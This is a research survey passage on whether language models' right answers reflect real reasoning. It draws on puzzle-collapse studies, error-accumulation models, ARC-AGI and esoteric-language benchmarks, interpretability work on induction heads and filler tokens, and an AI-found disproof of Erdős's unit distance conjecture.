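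Marcus and Goedecke could both be right about the training data. It may contain many descriptions of the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but no examples of the method being carried out for 255 moves in a row.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the collapse largely on the test's design. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. One objection was that the answers were too long. A move takes about ten tokens, so a full solution takes about $10(2^N - 1)$ tokens.

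| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The full list of moves for 13 discs does not fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the Apple researchers later removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs. But most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine discs, when the list still fitted easily. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

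This can't account for most of the failures the Apple researchers describe. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and saving space wouldn't explain an error that early.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always got it right, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The Apple researchers replied that allowing programs would be like letting a student use software in an integration exam. The models clearly knew the method, but programs for this puzzle are so common that writing one is weak evidence of reasoning, and it doesn't show that a model can carry out the method itself.

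The objection about River Crossing was stronger. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study had counted these cases as failures. The Apple researchers dropped these cases but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs. Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution at all, while the checking program accepted any valid solution.

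### Re-tests without these faults

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten discs. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs.

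They also had two copies of the model take turns, which made performance worse. The pair began to struggle at four discs, rarely breaking the rules but often moving discs back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had the models play the game one move at a time through a tool, which blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The accuracy of the ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, even though they had access to all their earlier moves.

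Su and colleagues suggest that writing a whole solution lets a model draw on complete solutions from its training data, while playing move by move can lead to positions those solutions don't include. Bhatia's small model for the 15-puzzle had a similar weakness. It failed when a game started from a position it handled well at the end of its own games. But Su and colleagues tested each model only once at each size, so chance may have affected their results.

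On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved even those with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat that holds four people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger puzzle is easier because a simple routine solves it. One pair stays with the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time. Each actor is always with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings.

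The result shows that a 2025 model could write about 200 correct moves in a row when a simple routine was enough. It also shows that a long answer isn't enough to cause failure, and that a larger puzzle isn't always harder. It isn't strong evidence of planning, because the routine stays the same as the number of pairs grows.

### How small errors can look like a collapse

As Lawsen also notes, rare mistakes add up over a long answer, so a sudden drop in accuracy may not mean that a model has stopped reasoning.

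Language models usually pick each token partly at random, which could be one source of such mistakes. The Apple researchers tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It still collapsed at eight discs. With the usual partly random choice, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different source of error, which would remain even without random choice. At each step of a repetitive task, a model needs only a few of the earlier tokens, but its attention also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up over a long text, and once their total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

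To turn this into a formula, they assume that the error can point in $q$ independent directions. In each direction its size follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation that grows in proportion to the number of steps $c$. The probability that the whole answer is correct is then

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{q/(2rc^2)} t^{q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt,$$

where $r$ measures how noisy the model's attention is and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which makes the result a probability. For $q = 2$, the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table uses this case with $r = 1/10{,}000$ and compares it with steps that fail independently of one another, at a rate chosen to give the same result at 100 steps.

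| Steps | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy is almost perfect on short answers but falls steeply as answers get longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the fall looks even steeper when accuracy is plotted against the number of discs, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves.

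Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi task, the model had to write the first $c$ moves for ten discs. They labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and they told the model to choose each disc by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 6 is 110, for example, so the last 1 is second from the right and the second-smallest disc moves. Although the model didn't have to work out a solution, accuracy still collapsed on long answers and followed the formula closely.

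The formula failed completely on one task, ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it fitted when the prompt made the model use a specific method. Raju and Netrapalli infer that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

They also used their theory to find a way to reduce errors. They had the model mark each digit with its place value during multiplication, so that it could locate the right digits more easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash with this prompt did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary one. Similar labels had helped Zhou and colleagues' small transformers with addition.

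The formula's good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter. A constant level of noise doesn't explain why Claude, in the Apple study, made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but only after move 100 with 10.

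Even so, the result weakens the common argument that abrupt collapse indicates pattern matching, because a model that follows the right method with a little noise can also collapse abruptly as problems grow. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* makes this argument when it proposes that real reasoning should get worse gradually, while pattern matching should collapse abruptly. The paper also places the collapse at the point where accuracy falls fastest, but any falling curve has such a point, even a gradual one.

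Engineers can also work around unreliable steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built from language models that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, making more than a million moves without a mistake. The result depends on the whole system, since the paper notes that leading models on their own become unreliable after five or six discs.

### Newer models on puzzles

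Tests of models from late 2025 show uneven progress. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* compared six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro did not, but it solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most models began to fail at the third. In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable throughout, while the others often collapsed. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube.

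Being good at one puzzle therefore didn't make a model good at the others. The models may have had different amounts of practice with each puzzle, or the puzzles may call for different abilities, but we can't tell which from the scores.

The table shows GPT-5's results on three grid puzzles from *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), with the number solved out of five and the average number of tokens as a measure of effort.

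| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 5 (1,206) | 5 (3,708) | 4 (21,926) | 0 (8,904) |
| Galaxies | 5 (8,991) | 2 (21,186) | 0 (17,833) | 0 (5,402) |
| Keen | 5 (2,319) | 5 (5,098) | 5 (13,840) | 0 (40,030) |

On Mosaic and Galaxies, GPT-5 wrote less when the puzzles became too hard, much as the earlier models had. On Keen, it wrote nearly three times as much as it had one level below but still solved nothing. Falling effort therefore can't be the only reason for failure. Each level had only five puzzles, so the scores are rough.

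More reasoning effort did help on another collection of puzzles. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest effort setting as with no reasoning, even though 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before the model answered. At medium effort, the score rose from 6.0% for GPT-5 to 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 9.3% for GPT-5.2. The best model in the study solved 27% of the puzzles when asked directly. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none.

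Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in how developers had trained those older models, and said the problem doesn't affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards. The article gives no scores to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The models in the puzzle tests described here are all older than GPT-5.5, so their failures don't contradict his claim.

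Subbarao Kambhampati explains progress on such tasks differently. He thinks the Apple study exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow after its training. In his view, newer models have raised this limit, probably in most cases without learning the underlying algorithm. Both he and Bubeck would expect newer models to solve the puzzles that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve. To test Kambhampati's view, researchers would have to keep making the puzzles larger while asking for only a few moves at a time, and see whether a new limit appears.

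### Familiar problems in rare programming languages

Sharma and Chopra kept the problems the same and changed the programming language. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as curiosities. Each language can in principle express any program that Python can. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript.

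| Language | How a program works | Projects tagged on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands act on a tape of numbers | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid and run in changing directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Everything is built from a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
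| Shakespeare | The code is the dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The models' prompts included the full documentation of each language. Without feedback, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points. The best result, 11.2%, came from GPT-5.4, which could run its program and correct it up to five times.

The perfect scores in Python show that the problems weren't too hard. But the esoteric languages are awkward as well as rare, and a competent programmer who can easily check for matching brackets in Python might struggle to do it in Brainfuck. The scores also don't simply follow rarity. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer projects than Brainfuck, and did better in Shakespeare than in Whitespace.

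Sharma and Chopra cite a study of rare languages derived from Python. In one, Pyth, examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. The contrast suggests that models learn a new language more easily when they can build on a familiar one. To measure the effect of rarity alone, a researcher could invent a language that is as convenient as Python but looks quite different.

Developers have little commercial reason to train models on esoteric languages, so contamination is less likely than with a famous benchmark whose scores appear in product announcements. The study's scores describe the state of the field in the first half of 2026, since the newest models it tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

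### The rise in ARC-AGI scores

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests aim to measure how well a system handles tasks it hasn't practised. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

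| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The early scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz gives the later ones in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, both from November 2026.

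People could solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games when the test came out, and within eight months a model's score had risen from almost nothing to nearly 80%. Scores also depend heavily on how the test is run. According to Mowshowitz, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows how two models from earlier in 2026 went wrong. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified the mirrored movement that was the key to the game. But it kept guessing that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi, and never acted on the right idea. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too soon. In another game, it wrongly concluded that it was dealing with a kind of timer and based its opening clicks on that assumption.

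GPT-5.5's mistake is a small example of the problem with unfamiliar tasks. The right idea was available to it, but it kept reverting to games from its training data.

### Better generalisation or a wider training distribution

A higher ARC-AGI score could mean that a model has become better at learning new tasks, or that such tasks are no longer new to it. Once a test is public, a developer can write programs that generate thousands of similar games and reward a model for winning them. The official games may stay secret, but they are then closer to the training distribution. Sharma and Chopra cite Goodhart's law here, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

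The two explanations can both be true, because wider training can improve generalisation. When Moisio and colleagues trained networks on a greater variety of sentences, the networks learned to handle a kind of sentence that was absent from their training data. In the same way, practice on many invented games might teach a model how to explore any game. The important question is how far the improvement extends beyond the kinds of task that developers added.

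Testing finished models on a new kind of task is one way to find out. The leading models of March 2026 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in roughly these conditions, which suggests that they were poor at learning such games from scratch. The models of November came out after the test had been public for months, so their scores are harder to interpret. If Fable 5.2 and Astra did well on a quite different set of previously unpublished games, targeted practice would be a much less likely explanation.

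Tests that developers have no reason to prepare for would also help show whether progress is general. If newer models wrote Befunge and Unlambda much better than older ones, without extra training in those languages, their progress would look general. If ARC-AGI scores kept rising while scores in rare languages stayed near zero, targeted training would be the more likely cause of the rise. The awkwardness of the languages would still complicate the comparison, but it would matter less for changes over time because it affects every generation of models alike.

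Testers could also record how much practice a model needs in a new game, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. A model that wins after twenty moves has learned faster than one that wins after two thousand, although both may be scored as wins. Even a model that wins quickly may not have understood the rule, because shortcuts can produce right answers to ARC-style puzzles.

The clearest evidence would come from the method researchers use with small models. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same data, but remove all puzzles and games resembling the test from one copy's data. If both copies did equally well, the ability must have come from the rest of their training. If only the copy trained on the puzzles and games succeeded, the gain came from a wider training distribution. The experiment would be expensive with a full-size model, and only the developers have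 the data to run it.

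## Whether right answers come from the right process

In one ARC-style puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Models usually receive such puzzles with each colour written as a number. Claude Sonnet 4 instead sorted the numbers that occur least often and returned the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the row 2 5 8, but for the row 5 2 8 the middle is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report this case in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a Santa Fe Institute study. Claude's rule fitted all the puzzle's examples and gave the right answer on the test, so nobody could tell from its score that it had used a different rule.

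Researchers therefore also study how models reach their answers. Some analyse the text that models write, and others examine the network's internal values.

### The rules behind right answers

Beger and colleagues gave three models 480 test grids from ConceptARC, a set of fairly simple ARC-style puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had to return the finished grid and the rule in words. The researchers compared these rules, and rules that people had written in an earlier study, with the ones the puzzles' designers intended. The last three columns of the table cover correct grids only.

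| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The percentages for people's rules leave out the 19% that were missing or unclear.

Some shortcuts would pass further tests. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the lowest shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This shortcut would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top of a solid one.

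The rule a model states may not be the one it used. In the text version of the puzzles, the stated rule matched the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of cases, but a model could find the grid first and then make up a rule to describe it. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people saw pictures, in which colours have no numerical order. Beger and colleagues avoided both problems in a small follow-up test that replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with symbols such as ! and ?. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so the model must have relied partly on the usual digits.

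When the models received pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they could state the intended rule. o3 stated it for 40% of the grids but got only 29% right, often because it misread the image.

Using more test grids for each puzzle makes shortcuts easier to detect. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model solved 63% of the grids on average, but no model solved all ten grids in more than 24% of the puzzles. The two figures would be equal if a model solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle. The models must often have used a rule that works only on some grids or made mistakes in applying the right one, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

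### Training on irrelevant working

Reasoning models write far more than a one-sentence rule. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University tested whether the content of this longer text matters. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

Each training example listed the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the correct path through the maze. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and the estimated distance left to the goal. Because the algorithm is exact, a program can check every step the network writes. For a second training set, the researchers kept each maze's correct path but shuffled the A\* steps, so that each maze came with the steps for a different one.

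The table shows how often networks trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes found a valid path.

| Working in the training data | Mazes of the same kind | Loop-free mazes with longer corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

When the researchers instead used training mazes with loops, networks trained on shuffled working solved 89.1% of new mazes of the same kind, compared with 56.2% for networks trained on correct working.

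The shuffled working contained nothing about the maze being solved, so its content can't explain the rise from 10% to 83%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than its meaning. The extra text may also give the network more computation before it outputs a path.

Networks trained on correct working sometimes found a valid path after writing invalid steps. This happened in about 2% of correct answers on loop-free mazes and 19% on mazes with loops. The standard is strict, since a single illegal step among thousands of tokens makes the whole working invalid. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the path then raised accuracy on the mazes with loops from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct answers with valid working fell from 81% to 43%.

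In other tasks, the content of the written steps clearly matters. For example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when Liang and colleagues removed the record of the current row from its steps.

### Dots in place of words

In an earlier study, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. In one task, the network receives a list of digit pairs and must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in both positions. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), and so do the second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

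A transformer with 34 million parameters scored 100% when it could produce dots before answering. Without the dots, it did much worse on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. The dots carry no information, but the network computes new internal values at each one. It can use each dot to add two of the pairs, and a later layer can check whether a third pair completes the sum.

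The network learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions whose steps could all be done at the same time, rather than solutions in which each step depended on the previous one. Dots also can't replace every chain of thought. They let a transformer do more work in parallel, but unlike written steps, they can't carry the result of one calculation back to the first layer to start another.

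### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects the answer of large open models. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately after it, and recorded the change in the probability of the model's original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score for a step $s$ is the average of the two changes:

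$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac12\left(|p_1 - p_1'| + |p_0 - p_0'|\right).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_1'$ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and $p_0$ and $p_0'$ are the corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. If altering the step lowers the probability from 90% to 50% when the earlier steps are intact and from 30% to 10% when they are altered, the score is 0.3.

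On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, meaning they changed the probability by at most half a percentage point. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work.

The method probably understates the importance of early steps. If a model has to answer after the second of twenty steps, it may give the right answer almost no probability whether or not that step is correct. The step then gets a low score even if everything later depends on it. The researchers did find that later steps score higher on average.

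They also removed the lower-scoring half of the steps and asked the model to answer from the rest, and accuracy hardly fell. But the remaining steps may contain results worked out in the deleted ones. A training experiment gives better evidence that some steps are unnecessary. After a smaller Nemotron model was trained on 300 of these shortened solutions, the average length of its solutions to new MATH problems fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. That model could therefore do without about a third of its text, which is less than the share of low-scoring steps might suggest.

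### Approximate retrieval or human-like reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze study, explains such findings with his hypothesis of approximate retrieval. As he describes it in Quanta Magazine, a model has absorbed a vast number of written solutions and combines pieces of them into a plausible new one. The text it writes before its answer makes the useful pieces more likely to come up, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, but that text doesn't have to describe how the model finds the answer.

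The hypothesis would also explain why reasoning models have improved steadily in mathematics and programming. In these fields, automatic checks can identify the stitched-together solutions that work, and training can reward them. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, adds that most such training ignores the content of the intermediate text. There is therefore little reason to expect training to make that text more valid.

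Sébastien Bubeck holds the opposing view that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. As evidence, he cites the chain of thought that the company released for one of the model's mathematical proofs. According to Quanta Magazine, however, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, and the company has not published raw chains since 2024. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests described above on the original chain. Even if the raw chain made sense, that wouldn't show that the written steps produced the answer.

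Kambhampati's hypothesis is also hard to test, because he doesn't say exactly where retrieval ends and reasoning begins. A model that combines familiar steps to solve a new problem could count as retrieving or reasoning. The maze study shows that a model's text doesn't have to describe its computation, but it doesn't show what the computation is.

### Finding a rule inside a network

Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers for every position in the text. Researchers can interpret these numbers with the logit lens, which shows what word the model would output if it stopped at that layer. This reveals what information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can delete part of the network, or replace some of its values with those from another example, and see whether the answer changes.

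The new ConceptARC puzzles provide the weaker kind of evidence. Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar internal values in the models even when the puzzles' rules were quite different. The models therefore represent these operations in a way that carries over between puzzles. But the similarity alone doesn't show that the models use this information to solve the puzzles.

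Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, traced a simple rule through a whole network. Suppose a text contains 7 Q K and later 7 Q, and the network has to continue the repetition with K. It can do this in two steps:

1. In the first layer, an attention head (one of the units that move information between positions) records at each position which symbol came before it. The position of K now carries the information that Q preceded it.
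2. At the final Q, a head in the second layer looks for a position that Q preceded. It finds K and copies it.

Researchers call the second head an induction head. The method works for any symbols and any length of repetition, so it should also work outside the training distribution. Song and colleagues trained a two-layer network on random rows in which a segment of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice, then tested it on repeated segments of 25 symbols with different symbol frequencies. After about 2,000 training steps, the error on the test rows dropped abruptly, just as the two layers began to work together. A one-layer network never learned the rule. Variety mattered here too, since networks trained on fewer than 740 different segments didn't learn the rule within 20,000 steps.

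Large models also depend on induction heads. Song and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 school mathematics problems with strings of symbols in place of the names of people and things. Accuracy fell from 87% to 10% when they disabled 250 induction heads, but only to 76% when they disabled 250 random heads. In two simpler language tasks, disabling induction heads did little harm on prompts with ordinary words but a lot on prompts with arbitrary symbols. Song and colleagues suggest that the models can rely on memorised facts for familiar prompts but need the copying rule for unfamiliar ones. The experiments show that the models need to copy, but they don't show that the models solve the rest of a problem by a general rule.

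### Combining two facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a transformer can learn to combine facts without writing out any intermediate steps. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", for example, it should work out when Barack's wife was born. The researchers invented facts of this form and trained a transformer on all the single facts and some of the combinations.

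The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but it then got at most 9% of new combinations right. After about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on them was close to 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. At first, the network mostly linked each question directly to its answer. Later, its lower layers found the person in the middle (Michelle), and its upper layers used that result to look up the second fact. The later in training the researchers replaced this intermediate result, the more often the answer changed.

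But even after two million training steps, accuracy stayed at zero on combinations of facts that had appeared only individually in training. The internal analysis showed that this was because the upper layers had stored only the facts that training had used as the second step of a combination, so they couldn't look up the others. The network had learned a way of combining facts but could apply it only to some of what it knew. A network can therefore score zero on an OOD test even though it has learned a rule.

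He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used a looped transformer, whose repeated layers let both reasoning steps draw on the same stored facts. After about a million training steps, this network did learn to combine facts it had seen only on their own. In a variant, they added training questions that used these facts only as the second reasoning step. The network again reached high accuracy late in training, but the researchers could no longer find the right person in its middle layers with the logit lens.

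The test scores did not show this difference, but it appeared when both networks learned 2,000 new facts. The first network could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a combination, but not as the second. The other network memorised the new facts but didn't learn to combine them. Even success on an OOD test can therefore come from different processes, which may generalise differently to the next test.

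### Lookup tables and hidden arithmetic

Pretrained language models can also combine facts internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines Claude 3.5 Haiku as it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers could see and manipulate an intermediate step inside the model before it answered "Austin".

The evidence on arithmetic is less clear. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", and describes, for example, a unit that favours results from 4 to 6. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude adds partly by using lookup tables. One internal feature activates when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that other studies have found more orderly mechanisms that process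 numbers digit by digit, and that nobody has yet combined these findings into a single account.

A lookup table can be part of a general method for addition rather than a shortcut. People who add on paper also remember that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and they can use this fact however long the numbers are. Whether a network can add numbers of any length depends on how it combines such facts and handles carries.

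Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied calculations that a model performs without writing them down. One of their tasks consists of problems such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Here da is 81, so the answer is 164. Adding meaningless filler, such as dots, between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Unlike the small network from 2024, neither model had been trained specifically to use filler.

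The researchers used the logit lens and found the intermediate values of the calculation at the positions of the dots. They then copied the internal values at those positions from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate number. The answer to the first problem rose from 236th to 15th among the model's candidate answers, but it became the model's actual answer only 6.4% of the time. The values at the dots therefore influence the result but don't fully determine it.

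The internal values can also show where a calculation goes wrong. In another task, DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. When it answered incorrectly, it had usually recalled both numbers but failed to add them, since the numbers were present at the dots and their sum was missing.

The models were carrying out the steps of the calculation even though the dots showed none of them. An unfaithful or irrelevant chain of thought is therefore no evidence that a model has failed to apply a rule internally. The networks that wrote A\* steps for the wrong maze may also have been working out the right path as they wrote. The text can also match the computation. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in words, each intermediate value appeared internally just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues knew what to look for because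 they chose tasks with a few clear intermediate values. In a long mathematical proof, researchers may not know which internal steps to expect.

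## AI solutions of open problems as evidence

Mathematicians can judge a proof without knowing how its author found it. In 2026, AI systems settled many questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Because nobody had these proofs, they couldn't have been in the training data, so contamination can't explain the results as it might explain a high score on a public benchmark.

The training data did contain earlier attempts, theorems from neighbouring fields and experts' guesses about the answer. It therefore matters what exactly was new:

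- **A new answer** settles a question that was open.
- **A new combination** joins techniques that existed but that nobody had used together for this purpose.
- **A new technique** adds a method or construction that didn't exist before.

If the answer to an open problem is new, the model cannot have copied a finished proof. A solution that combines known techniques in a new way is a research-level version of the compositional tests with strings and sentences. A solution that requires a new technique is the most demanding test, because one of the parts is missing from the training data. The line between the last two cases is not sharp, since any new technique consists of smaller, familiar steps.

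### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ is large. Nine points in a row, each one unit from the next, give eight such pairs. A three-by-three grid gives twelve, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains.

Erdős used a large square grid but chose a distance longer than the one between neighbours. In a grid of whole-number points, a point has one partner at squared distance $m$ for each way of writing $m$ as $a^2+b^2$, counting signs and order. Shrinking the grid then makes the chosen distance 1.

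| Squared distance | Prime factors | Partners of a point far from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |

Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of partners, but larger primes require a larger grid. This gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$, which grows only slightly faster than $n$ because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

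In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\varepsilon > 0$ is fixed. According to OpenAI (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a system for searching through proof strategies.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and traced its ideas. The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these with richer number systems called number fields, whose degree measures roughly how many independent directions they have. Erdős used a single field with larger and larger primes, an approach that gives the same rate whichever field one picks. The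 model's proof keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree grow.

As the degree $f$ increases, a fixed prime splits into more and more factors, and these supply extra partners without a need for larger primes. Suppose there are about $b^f$ points with about $a^f$ partners each, where $a$ and $b$ are both above 1. Then

$$a^f = (b^f)^{\ln a/\ln b},$$

so the number of partners is a fixed power of the number of points, as the disproof requires. The simplified proof gives a power of only about $6\times10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, soon raised it to 0.014.

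Most of the proof's ingredients were already known. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of suitable fields, and other mathematicians had used such towers for error-correcting codes and for packing spheres. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting step. Alon and colleagues describe letting the degree grow as a novel ingredient in this setting. Jacob Tsimerman, one of those colleagues, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but that seemed daunting and often doesn't work out.

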